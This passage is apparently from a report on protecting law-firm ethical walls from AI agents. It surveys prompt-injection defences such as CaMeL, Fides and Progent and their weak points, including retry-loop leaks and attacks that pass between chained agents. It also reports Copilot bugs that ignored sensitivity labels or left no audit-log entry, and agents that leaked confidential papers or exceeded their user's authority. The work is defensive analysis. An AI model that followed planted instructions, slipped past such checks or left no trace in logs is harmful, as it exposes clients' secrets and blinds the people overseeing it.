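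Some designs release small answers automatically. Costa and colleagues suggest that a policy could accept a yes or no taken from untrusted text, because one word leaves little room for planted instructions. They propose the same exception for confidential data, but it would suit an auction badly, because a yes or no to "Has the other bidder raised its limit?" would reveal confidential information. Zhou and Zhang add that a yes or no can decide whether confidential data leaves, if the question is whether somebody has approved a draft for release. The software therefore has to check who gave the answer and whether that person had the authority.

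A firm can also avoid many releases by choosing a different plan, and Zhou and Zhang think least privilege should begin with that choice. An agent could find out who is free on Tuesday by reading the calendars, without opening either bidder's files. Calendars also reveal information, but much less than a price limit does.

### CaMeL plans before it reads

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is one of the best-known systems of this kind. It builds on an idea of Simon Willison's, which is to use two models and never let the one in charge read untrusted text. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which extends the system, describes how it works:

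1. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a plan as a short computer program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the plan and calls the tools.
3. When the plan needs something from a document, such as a date, a second model with no tools reads the document and returns the value.
4. The interpreter stores the value with a record of where it came from and who may read it.
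5. Before each tool call, the interpreter applies the organisation's rules to those records and allows or refuses the call.

An instruction hidden in the seller's email can corrupt a value, for instance by supplying a wrong date, but it can't reach the planning model. This isolation also makes the agent less flexible. If the partner asks it to do whatever a client's email requests, the planning model would have to see the email to plan the next steps.

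CaMeL's protection assumes that the user, the planning model and the tools are trustworthy, and that only the data may be hostile. It also has no mathematical proof. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this partly to the restricted form of Python used for the plans, because its features make them hard to analyse in advance and rule out strong guarantees about information flow.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies two gaps in CaMeL. First, CaMeL raises a variable's label only on the path a program takes, although the path it skips can also reveal a secret. Second, the loop that retries a failed plan runs outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Each attempt can therefore reveal one bit, whether the rules blocked it, and nothing limits how often that happens. One bit is harmless in most settings, but twenty bits are enough to identify one figure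 among a million.

Garby and colleagues also reran CaMeL on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office and household jobs and plants hostile instructions in the data. With the rules on, completed runs fell from 32 of 48 to 18 of 48 with one model, and from 34 of 48 to 18 of 48 with another. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 attacked runs without the rules and in none of 588 with them.

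Planning before reading therefore stopped nearly all the attacks by itself, and the rules stopped the last few but cut the amount of work completed by almost half. An ethical wall needs the rules more than those figures suggest, because planning first doesn't prevent the planning model from sending Ana the wrong file by mistake.

Agents that call each other need a further safeguard, because one agent's untrusted data can reach the next as a trusted request. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and Bartsch (2026) built an attack that succeeded this way even though every agent was running CaMeL. They then sent instructions and data between agents through separate channels. Attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent and 0.0% with the separate channels.

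### Fides keeps the text out of sight

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built Fides, which tracks both kinds of label throughout an agent's loop of reading, deciding and acting. Suppose the partner asks the agent to summarise this week's emails on Matter A and send the summary to Ana.

1. The agent calls the email tool. Outsiders wrote some of the emails, so the software stores their text in variables and shows the planning model only the variables' names.
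2. The planning model asks a separate model, which has no tools, to summarise the variables. The summary goes into a new variable, with a label computed from all its sources.
3. The planning model asks to send that variable to Ana.
4. The software checks the labels, fills in the text and sends it.

If one of the emails came from Matter B, the summary's list would shrink to the partner alone, and step 4 would fail.

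Unlike CaMeL, Fides lets the planning model open a variable and read it, so the agent can attempt tasks in which the next step depends on what a document contains. Reading the variable raises the label on the agent's context, which limits what the agent may do from that point on.

The guarantee, called explicit secrecy, is that restricted data never flows directly to somewhere it isn't allowed to go. It doesn't cover what an observer can infer from the agent's choices. If Ben can see that the agent booked a room for a lender straight after reading Bidder A's file, he may infer something about its contents even though none of its text reached him. Noninterference would cover that case, but Costa and colleagues rejected it as too strict because it would essentially stop an agent from doing anything publicly visible after reading a secret. Explicit secrecy also doesn't cover timing and similar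 side effects.

By default, the published Fides design checks labels only before tool calls and treats the reply to the user as harmless, which makes that default unsuitable for an ethical wall. Costa and colleagues note that a developer can add an earlier check. Without it, Ben could ask a question and read an answer drawn from Matter A. The design assumes an honest user whom outsiders want to exploit, but a barrier also has to restrict users who aren't allowed to see the documents, so the firm would still need permission-aware search.

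AgentDojo shows what the checks cost. These are the shares of tasks that agents running on GPT-4o completed with no attack under way:

| Design | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Fides with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The researchers counted 152 successful attacks against the ordinary agent without checks and none against any design with them. Many of the tasks that agents could no longer complete with the checks were ones the rules were meant to stop, such as reading a file and making whatever payment it specifies. Others failed because GPT-4o, a model from 2024, confused the variables' names. Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a stronger model, up from 41%, so current models probably lose fewer tasks.

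The test is a poor guide to the auction for two reasons. Costa and colleagues hid text from the planning model only when the text was untrusted, never because it was confidential. They also marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so the labels were correct by design. No law firm knows in advance which of its documents will cause trouble.

### How often must a person approve?

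Kolluri and colleagues, several of whom also worked on Fides, accept that such defences can cut the share of completed tasks by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison with ordinary agents is unfair, because an ordinary agent in a sensitive job has to ask a person before every consequential step. Labels let the software ask only when it can't establish that a step follows the rules.

The agent Prudentia extends Fides with knowledge of the labels and rules, so that it can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks and needed about 19 approvals in total, or roughly one for every four tasks it completed. Fides completed 75.7% and needed about 37 approvals. With o3-mini and no approvals, Prudentia completed 59.1% of tasks, Fides 50.1% and an ordinary agent 24.3%.

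Prudentia can cut the number of requests further by asking the user to vouch for a document once rather than approve each action that follows from it. If a client's email lists ten jobs, the partner answers one question instead of ten.

However, the rule behind these figures is too weak for an ethical wall. Kolluri and colleagues allow a message if its recipients are on the list or if no untrusted text influenced the decision to send it. They treat the second case as a deliberate release. That is sensible against prompt injection, where the danger is an outsider's influence. But an agent that had read only the firm's own papers could mistakenly email Bidder B's limit to Ana, and this rule would allow it. A firm would have to check every message against the recipient list, and would probably have more blocked messages than there were in these tests.

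### LLMbda and its proof

Garby and colleagues set out to prove that labels work even when an agent writes and runs its own code. Their small programming language, LLMbda, attaches a label to every value and every conversation with a model. A program can read something restricted in a side conversation and then discard that conversation, which keeps the main conversation's label low.

Their central theorem is a form of noninterference that allows for models picking words at random. Suppose Ben's program runs in two situations that differ only in Bidder A's limit. Let Δ be the statistical distance between the probabilities of its visible results in the two situations, where 0 means that every result is equally likely in both. Let *d*₁ and *d*₂ be the chances that the program fails to finish in each. Then

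Δ ≤ (*d*₁ + *d*₂) / 2

If the program always finishes, Ben learns nothing from its results. If it fails to finish 2% of the time in one situation and 4% of the time in the other, the distance is at most 0.03. A run that the rules block counts as unfinished, so Ben can still learn a little from a refusal.

The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and it covers the same interpreter that calls the model. This is a stronger position than CaMeL's, where the rules are defined only by what the Python code does. The proof covers every program in the interpreter's language, including code from a model that an attacker fully controls.

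The theorem holds only if somebody labels the sources correctly and puts a check in front of every tool that can send data out. It also relies on a simplified model of the world that treats all data sources as part of the program. A second theorem shows that a program can choose to trust an outsider's text without weakening the protection of secrets. Declassification weakens that protection by definition, and no theorem can establish that a particular release was wise.

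Garby and colleagues tested Randori, an agent that first tries out its plan on simulated tools so that error messages from real data can't influence the code it writes. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, it completed 36 of 48 runs with each of two models and 31 with a third. Attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it specified, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. When the researchers removed the agent's ability to trust outside text, those attacks failed, but the agent also failed more of the legitimate tasks.

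The result covers sixteen different tasks in one imaginary bank, and the margin of error on completed tasks is around 20 percentage points. It shows that a working agent can be built on a proof of this kind. Nobody has yet shown this for a law firm's document store, email and calendar together.

### Rules about actions

Other systems control what the agent may do, regardless of where its information came from. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) checks every tool call against rules about the tool and its inputs. A rule might allow email only to addresses on Ana's team. A language model writes the rules from the user's request and updates them as the task proceeds. A logic program compares each new version with the old one, and the new rules take effect at once unless they allow something extra, in which case somebody has to approve them.

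On AgentDojo, Progent cut successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0% while the agent completed about as many tasks as before, even though the test approved every request for wider permissions. When a person reviewed the requests, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of updates needed a decision. But Progent doesn't track where the text of a message came from, so if the rules let the agent write to Ana, it could send her Bidder B's limit.

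AC4A, which also checks each request an agent makes, has the same blind spot. It arranges resources as a tree, so that permission for a year covers its months and days. A firm could arrange clients, matters and folders in the same way. AC4A subtracts the granted permissions from those a request needs, and refuses the request if any remain. Sharma and Grossman note that a legal department could grant the permissions instead of the user. Each application has to report correctly which resources a request touches, and AC4A does not verify the report.

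SEAgent, described in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to an information barrier. It uses mandatory access control, in which the organisation sets the rules and individual users can't waive them. Every agent, tool and document database has a fixed label, and the software tracks the path of information between them. The rules determine which paths to allow, block or refer to the user. A firm could block any path from Matter B's database to a tool that writes to Ana's team, but only if each matter has its own database, because a single label can't separate two matters held in the same one.

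SEAgent stopped every attack in its tests and completed about as many tasks as an unprotected agent. But Ji and colleagues assume that agents don't overstep unless hostile text prompts them to. Cyberhaven's agents published confidential papers with no attacker involved, so that assumption leaves out a large part of what a barrier is for. Fixed rules about paths might still catch such mistakes, but SEAgent's tests don't measure how often.

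### A separate environment for each matter

A firm can avoid most label tracking by keeping the two matters apart from the start. Each task runs in its own environment, with a document store and memory used only for that matter and credentials that open nothing else. The agent drafting advice for Bidder A then cannot reach Bidder B's limit, even if it makes a mistake or obeys a planted instruction. Everything the agent reads has the same list of permitted readers, so combining documents does not shorten the list.

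This extends Sandhu's separate sign-in for each project to the agent's notes and passwords. An agent that holds a password with broad access can undo the separation. Zhou and Zhang describe systems in which an intermediary keeps the password and carries out approved requests, so the agent never has it.

Isolation can make a system less able to complete jobs that need several tools. IsolateGPT puts each application in its own compartment, with a central model that plans the work and passes tasks between them. Ji and colleagues measured a fall of up to 34% in the share of tasks it completed. They also got a planted document past its defences, which suggests that a model that reads from all parts of an otherwise divided system is a weak point. Their own system competes with IsolateGPT, so an independent test would be welcome.

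Separating work by matter should disrupt it less than separating it by application, because most legal work stays within one matter but uses email, documents and a calendar together. Ana and Ben would rarely notice the separation, but the partner would notice it whenever a task needed both files. Labels and individual approvals are worth the extra effort for those tasks.

### What gets lost between components

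A restriction can be lost between the parts of a system even when each part works correctly. In their November 2026 survey, Zhou and Zhang give the example of a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The written policy records both limits, but the system then issues the agent a credential that covers only permission to send mail. The mail service verifies the credential and would accept any text for any recipient.

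They state the general requirement as a condition. Let *P* be the approved policy and *M*(*P*) the credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ gives every effect that those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's own terms, and ⟦*P*⟧ is everything the policy permits. Then

α(ℰ(*M*(*P*))) ⊆ ⟦*P*⟧

The implementation must allow only effects that the approved policy permits. Suppose the partner approves a four-line staffing email to Ana. If the agent's credential would also let it write to Ben, or send Ana a different text, the system violates this condition even if the agent never does either, and watching the agent would not reveal the fault. If the controls instead block something the policy permits, they hinder work but leave the restriction intact.

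Software can check the condition automatically if somebody writes the policy and each tool's description in a suitably limited logical language, the translation into that language errs towards including too many effects, and no tool can bypass the controls. An update may leave a tool's name and inputs unchanged but give it effects that no longer fit the policy, for example by making a language-translation tool send its text to an outside service.

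Withdrawing permission exposes another gap, because work already under way may carry on. Suppose Ana leaves Matter A at noon. What the firm can still prevent depends on how far her agent has got:

- If it hasn't yet read a document, the store can refuse it.
- If it saved notes at eleven, the firm needs separate controls on how anyone uses them.
- If it has handed an email to the mail service, cancelling her credential won't cancel the email. The mail service has to cooperate.
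- If the email has arrived, nothing can call the information back.

A request that timed out is worse, because nobody knows whether it went through. Blocking a second attempt doesn't show whether the first succeeded, so Zhou and Zhang want the system to keep a record of the request and the permission behind it until the service confirms the outcome. Agents that serve several people add another difficulty. In VERA, a system they survey, an agent authorised by two people stays available when one authorisation ends, as long as the other is still valid. If Ana and the partner both use an agent on Matter A and Ana's authorisation ends, the agent should keep working for the partner, but the firm has to make sure it no longer reports to Ana.

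### Correct labels, complete coverage and sound releases

The first reason not to rely on these systems is that their labels can be wrong. Ben's misfiled price memo would get Matter A's list of readers, as would every summary the agent makes from it, so CaMeL, Fides and LLMbda would all deliver Bidder B's limit to Ana without breaking a rule. The problem would be worse at the firms iManage describes, which leave most documents open to all staff, because labels copied from their access lists would let nearly everything through. None of the experiments on these systems measured what happens when some labels are wrong.

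If a firm gives every doubtful document the strictest label, one unlabelled attachment could make a whole day's work partner-only, because labels spread to any work that draws on the document. The partner would then have to spend hours approving emails.

The next weakness is incomplete coverage. CaMeL's tracking did not cover its retry loop, and Progent's simplest version does not cover tools built into the agent itself. The largest gap is probably that the partner can copy a paragraph from a labelled memo into an ordinary email, which has no label.

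Releases also depend on people. Whoever approves the staffing email has to judge whether it hints at Bidder B's plans, which requires knowing those plans. Ana can't be asked, so the approver has to be the partner or a compliance officer who is allowed to see both files. Kolluri and colleagues recommend showing the approver where each piece of a message came from, but they left the design of such a screen to later work.

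These objections are serious, but they apply less widely than the objections to trusting a model. Misfiling a memo exposes that memo and whatever the agent derives from it, while a model that follows a planted instruction can expose everything in its context. An opponent who can send two hundred emails also gains much less against a fixed rule, because the rule produces the same result each time. And people can look for wrong labels, uncovered tools and careless approvals before anything leaks, but they can't find a model's next mistake in advance.

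A firm whose matter folders have accurate access lists can separate its agents by matter and gain most of the protection straight away, leaving labels for the few people who work on both sides. A firm whose folders are open to everyone would first have to correct the lists, because the software would otherwise enforce the wrong ones.

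## What counts as a breach by an AI system, and how could a firm prove there was none?

Software rules outside the model can fail even when documents are labelled correctly and nobody is attacking the system. In January 2026, Microsoft customers reported that Copilot Chat was summarising emails marked confidential, although their organisations had set rules to keep such emails away from it. Microsoft tracked the fault as CW1226324.

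Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) explains that administrators can exclude a sensitivity label, such as Confidential, and Copilot must then leave out every email or document that carries it. A coding error let Copilot pick up labelled emails from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders seem to have been unaffected.

Customers first reported the problem on 21 January, and Microsoft issued an alert on 3 February. According to The Stack's *28 days later, Copilot is probably not ingesting confidential email anymore*, Microsoft found the error and began deploying a fix within three hours, but was still monitoring the rollout on 19 February. The Stack adds that Microsoft hadn't made clear whether the fault began on 21 January or earlier.

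Microsoft argued that nobody had gained "access to information they weren't already authorized to see", because the users had written these emails themselves, but it conceded that Copilot should have excluded them. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Copilot Ignored Sensitivity Labels, Processed Confidential Emails* calls this defence technically true but beside the point, since the rules governed what the AI could process and it wasn't authorised to process these emails. The emails may also have included other people's words, as TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* presumes that Copilot could read whole threads in those folders, including incoming messages.

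Microsoft's defence would do little to reassure Bidder B. Suppose the partner has emailed Ben about Bidder B's limit and labelled the email confidential so that Copilot won't use it. The partner then asks Copilot to help draft advice for Bidder A, and the fault lets Copilot draw on the email. The partner was authorised to see everything Copilot used, yet Bidder B's secret may have shaped the advice to its rival. The Stack asked Microsoft whether sensitive information had crossed boundaries within any customer's organisation, and Microsoft didn't answer.

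### Does a machine's reading count?

Under Microsoft's reasoning, harm occurs only if a person sees something they shouldn't. Pereyra, whose company Harvey sells ethical-wall software, argues that an agent breaches the wall as soon as it opens a walled document, whether or not anything it produces reaches the lawyer.

Taken literally, that rule is too broad. Backup software and virus scanners read both bidders' files every night, and nobody regards a virus scan as a leak. Ana's agent is different because it is writing something for Ana. If Ben's notes are in its context, they can change its draft without being mentioned, and Ana can't tell by reading the draft. Pereyra's rule is more convincing if it covers only software that works for one side.

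Counting a breach only once a person learns something has the opposite fault, because the leak may be impossible to detect. The legal tests don't require proof that anyone learned anything. KPMG lost although the prince hadn't proved a leak, and Virtu paid a penalty without proof that anyone had misused the gap in its barrier. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to client information as well as its disclosure, but it doesn't address access by a program.

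Under these tests, a firm could lose even if no judge decided whether an AI system breaches a barrier merely by reading a document. If the records showed that Ana's agent had opened Ben's notes, Bidder B could use those records as evidence that the barrier didn't work. The firm would then have to explain why the notes hadn't affected Ana's work and why the same thing wouldn't happen again.

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on whether an AI system breaches an ethical wall merely by reading a walled document. The closest decision, from December 2026, concerned a different kind of restriction.

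### The folder on Tillman's hard drive

Alan Tillman was defending himself against a trademark claim by Airbnb in a federal court in Kansas. Airbnb had to give him confidential documents, including settlement agreements, marketing data and an expert's report. They were subject to a protective order, which limits what a party may do with documents it receives in a lawsuit. Under one clause, anyone who "intends to submit" confidential material to an AI tool had to certify in writing beforehand that the tool could delete the material, that unauthorised people couldn't reach it and that the environment was secure.

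Tillman kept the documents on his own computer and let Codex, an AI agent from OpenAI, open the folder while working on his case. He hadn't certified anything. *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission* (Robinson, 2026) reports Tillman's defence that "nothing has been uploaded" because the files had stayed on his drive. Tillman conceded that the program had reviewed the expert's report.

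Magistrate Judge Jennifer Wieland ruled on 2 December that Tillman had violated the order. She barred him from using AI on Airbnb's confidential material, told him to move the files to where his AI tools could not access them, and awarded Airbnb its expenses for the sanctions motion. She refused to ban AI from the whole case. Tillman had asked her to rewrite the clause so that "submission" meant an AI program's intentional selection, retrieval, indexing or review of the material. She considered this unnecessary and noted that his conduct would meet his own definition.

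The ruling weakens the argument that an AI may read whatever its user may read. Tillman was entitled to read Airbnb's documents, just as Copilot's users were entitled to read their own emails, but the court treated the AI's access as a separate event that needed its own safeguards. At a hearing in September, Wieland had said she could not see how giving Codex access to all the documents differed from submitting them. Her position goes further than that of Pereyra, who says the breach occurs when an agent opens a document.

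But Wieland was interpreting one word in a clause that both parties had accepted, and either side can still file objections with the district judge. Codex also belongs to an outside company, whereas an ethical wall separates colleagues. Tillman's agent had reviewed at least one document, so the case didn't involve an agent that has access but opens nothing.

Its most useful lesson for the auction may be that consent letters can specify what a firm's AI systems may open. Both bidders had to consent before the firm could act for them, so the firm could have included those terms in the same letters. A court could then apply the terms instead of having to decide what it means for a machine to read a document.

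### An outsider or a tool?

Courts in privilege disputes have also had to decide whether giving information to an AI service counts as disclosing it to someone. Disclosure to an outsider can end a client's right to withhold a document.

Bradley Heppner, a former executive facing fraud charges in New York, used Anthropic's Claude to analyse his legal position after he learned that he was under investigation. Some of what he typed came from his lawyers. FBI agents later seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges, and he claimed that they were privileged. In February 2026, the trial judge, Rakoff (2026), in *United States v. Heppner*, held that they were not, for three reasons:

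- Claude isn't a lawyer, so these were not communications between a client and a lawyer.
- They weren't confidential. Anthropic's privacy policy at the time allowed it to train on what users typed and to disclose data to third parties, including government regulators.
- Heppner hadn't used Claude to obtain legal advice from it, and his lawyers hadn't told him to use it. Rakoff regarded this as a closer question.

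Rakoff also rejected a claim under the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, because the documents neither came from Heppner's lawyers nor reflected their strategy. He added in a footnote that if any of the information Heppner typed in had been privileged, Heppner gave up the privilege by sharing it with Claude and Anthropic, just as he would have by telling any other third party.

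Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call the *Heppner* ruling flawed and ask whether a defendant who used an AI translator would also lose privilege. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends the ruling, arguing that generative AI takes part in a conversation instead of merely processing text.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, another federal court took the opposite view of what an AI service is, holding that ChatGPT and similar platforms are "tools, not persons" and that using one doesn't waive work-product protection. Kilpatrick's *Recent Decisions Spark Questions on Generative AI, Privilege, and Privacy Expectations* notes that Warner, unlike Heppner, had no lawyer. The doctrines also differ. Telling an outsider usually ends attorney-client privilege, but work-product protection normally survives unless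 the material reaches an opponent or is likely to.

Two rulings in March 2026 depended on the kind of AI service and its terms. In *Morgan v. V2X*, a Colorado court allowed the parties to use AI on confidential documents if they met certain confidentiality conditions. Kirkland & Ellis' *A Federal Court Charts a Path on AI* (2026) reports that the court also protected an unrepresented party's AI-assisted preparation, but not the name of the tool. According to eDiscovery Today's *Access to Open AI Tools for Reviewing Discovery Materials Denied by Court* (2026), a Kansas court in *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals* barred publicly available ("open") AI tools, even for documents that were not otherwise protected. Sidley Austin's *Generative AI in Discovery* contrasts open tools with "closed" or secure tools, which the restriction didn't cover.

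Most of Rakoff's reasons wouldn't apply if Ana used a closed system to work on the firm's letter of advice. She is a lawyer doing her client's work, and her firm's contract would presumably stop the provider from training on the letter or disclosing it. Bidder A itself is at more risk, because if its finance director pasted the letter into a public chatbot, the seller could cite Rakoff's footnote in a later lawsuit. His ruling doesn't bind other judges, but it was the first in the country on this question.

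These cases don't settle what an ethical wall requires. A closed system helps with privilege by keeping the letter inside the firm, but it doesn't by itself keep the letter from Ben, who is also inside the firm.

### What professional bodies have told firms

Formal Opinion 512, the American Bar Association's July 2024 guidance on generative AI, warns about AI tools that keep learning from what lawyers enter. Even if only the firm's own lawyers use such a tool, it might later reveal one client's information to a lawyer whom an ethical wall bars from seeing it, or to one who uses the information for another client without realising where it came from.

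Opinion 512 defines the harm as a person receiving the information, but it requires lawyers to get the client's informed consent before they enter the information into a self-learning tool. Standard wording in an engagement letter isn't enough. The opinion offers less guidance on the systems that most concern Ana and Ben. An agent that searches the document store can carry Bidder B's limit across the wall without permanently learning anything.

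In its guide to AI, the Illinois ARDC, which regulates the state's lawyers, points out that the database behind a RAG system may belong to a different company from the language model, and often keeps confidential text word for word for long periods. It tells lawyers to find out which subcontractors the system uses and what protection each one promises. Tillman ran into this problem when he told Airbnb that he could delete his own folder but could not certify what happened in the provider's backups.

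American broker-dealers have more detailed guidance from FINRA, the industry body that supervises them. The *GenAI* chapter of FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) states that FINRA's rules are meant to be technologically neutral and continue to apply when a firm uses AI, so a firm must still have a supervisory system reasonably designed for its business. The report also recommends effective information barriers for firms that trade exchange-traded products, but it doesn't mention AI in that context.

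FINRA has warned that AI agents may act beyond their user's authority and that their many steps can be hard to trace or reconstruct (Mondaq, *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI*). Either problem could defeat an information barrier. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA asks firms to describe their experience with agents so that it can prepare further guidance.

Other regulators have also relied mainly on existing duties. The FCA said in September 2025 that it planned no extra rules for AI. Two months later, the SEC told firms that its examiners would check whether they had adequate procedures for supervising AI. When the SRA authorised an AI-driven law firm, Garfield.Law, in 2025, it sought assurance that the firm could keep client information confidential and guard against conflicts of interest. None of these statements defines when an AI system has breached an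 information barrier.

### Bidder B asks what happened

Suppose Bidder B narrowly loses the auction and asks the firm whether Ana's team knew its limit. Pereyra lists what a court wants to know about a screen: who was behind it, when it went up, what measures the firm took and whether the firm can prove that they worked. With AI agents, he argues, the firm must prove the same things about the software acting for each lawyer. It would need four kinds of record:

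1. The barrier's own history, including when the firm set it, which matters and people it covered, and who changed it later. A barrier that began a week after the agents did would leave that week unexplained.
2. Everything each agent retrieved, with the time, the person it was working for and the permissions it used.
3. Everything that entered each agent's context. This includes saved notes, cached answers and messages from other agents, which a record of searches would miss.
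4. Where each output went, including drafts, emails, saved files and requests to outside services.

FINRA's December 2025 report discusses keeping logs of prompts and outputs, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags GenAI, cyber fraud, and sales practices in 2026 regulatory agenda* (2025). A log of only what Ana typed and what the agent answered would leave out the middle two items on this list. It would contain her question about price and the finished draft, but not show that the model had Ben's notes in its context when it wrote the draft.

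A log that stores the agent's full context becomes another copy of both bidders' secrets, and the people who maintain it can read both files. A log of document numbers is safer, but it may not be enough to establish what the agent saw if somebody has since edited or deleted the document. Whoever investigates for Bidder B also can't simply show Bidder B the log, because some entries may reveal what Bidder A was doing.

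The firm may not be able to keep these records private either. In May 2026, a federal court ordered the plaintiff in a lawsuit to hand over the AI prompts that its expert had used to analyse documents. Arnold & Porter's *Court Rules Expert's AI Prompts Are Fair Game Under Rule 26* (2026) reports that the district court put the order on hold after the plaintiff objected on several grounds, including that the prompts didn't exist. If the order's reasoning survives, a firm's AI records could help its opponents as well as its defence. Not keeping them is also risky, because an English court may expect the firm to prove that its barrier worked.

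How much the records can prove depends on how the firm set up its agents. If Ana's agent had credentials for Matter A only, the firm can show that the agent could not open Ben's file, and then needs only to rule out misfiled documents, shared notes and training. If the agent could open both files but the log shows no access to Matter B, the firm's case depends on the log being complete.

The partner's agent is the hardest to defend. Its log would contain documents from both matters, which both bidders allowed the partner to see, so the firm would have to show that Bidder B's limit did not influence the advice to Bidder A. The firm could run the same request again without Matter B's documents and compare the answers. That would be weaker evidence, because a model's output is partly random and the vendor may have replaced the model since the auction. The firm would have better evidence if it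 could show that the agent worked from one file at a time, or that a person checked each text before it went out.

### When the log is missing an entry

On 4 July 2025, Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security company Pistachio, noticed that Microsoft 365 Copilot sometimes summarised a file without recording that it had opened the file. He had been testing a product that relied on those records. The gap could occur by chance, and a user who knew about it could also cause it deliberately, according to Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*.

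Microsoft rated the fault "important", one step below "critical". It told Korman that a full fix would be out on 17 August and that it didn't plan to notify customers, because the fix would reach them automatically. Korman later learned that another researcher had reported the same fault a year earlier. heise online's *AI assistant* also reports that Microsoft had known for months and informed neither customers nor the public.

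Korman concluded that any organisation that used Copilot before the fix probably has an incomplete log. He didn't measure how often entries went missing, and his company sells security products, but he found the gap by accident during routine testing, which suggests that it wasn't rare. A fix can't restore the missing entries. If the auction had taken place that spring, the firm could have handed over its logs in good faith without knowing that they might omit the relevant visit.

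Investigators also need to search the right log entries. When logging works, Microsoft records a file that Copilot opens as a Copilot interaction, not as an ordinary file access by the user. A search only for lawyers opening files in Matter B would miss everything their AI assistants had read.

Another gap affected the record of changes to the barrier itself. *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (Knowles, 2026) found that Microsoft's tool for building agents failed to record certain administrative actions from at least 29 August to 25 September 2025. The missing actions concerned how people shared and published agents, how users signed in to them, and the agents' logging settings. During those weeks, somebody could have made Matter A's agent available to more people, or changed what it logged, without leaving the usual record.

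Audit logs are still useful despite these faults, but a firm should avoid basing its whole defence on a vendor's log of its own product. The document store separately records which account opened which file, and comparing the two logs could expose a missing entry. This works only if the agent opens files through the store each time. A RAG system that answers from its own index may use a passage without contacting the store.

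### What the vendors say they enforce

Harvey, Intapp and iManage all say their products can extend a firm's existing barriers to AI. According to Pereyra, Intapp's software holds the list of walls between matters, and iManage's controls who may open each document. Harvey says its system adopts both sets of restrictions and enforces them when an agent retrieves documents, retains context or produces an answer. Pereyra advises firms against setting up a separate list of walls for their AI, because the two lists can become inconsistent.

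These are the vendors' claims about their own products. No independent test of any of them appears to have been published, so there is no public figure for how often a walled document gets through. Pereyra's claim about output is the hardest to assess. Software can check whether an agent has permission to open Ben's notes, but once the notes are in the agent's context, deciding whether a draft reveals the limit takes judgement.

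Microsoft also had a documented rule for keeping labelled emails away from Copilot, but customers found that it didn't work for two ordinary folders. Harry Mylonas, a specialist in cloud governance, told The Stack that "your security is only as strong as the provider's latest code push." A barrier that works when a firm buys it may stop working after an update the firm didn't ask for and may not notice.

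A firm can test for this itself. After Microsoft's fix, Office365ITPros sent an email labeled confidential about an invented "Project Bunny" and then asked Copilot about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents because the email was sensitive. The exclusion rule had worked, and the reply was harmless because the tester had written the email. A law firm that ran the same test across an ethical wall would have to count that reply as a failure, since it confirms that the project exists.
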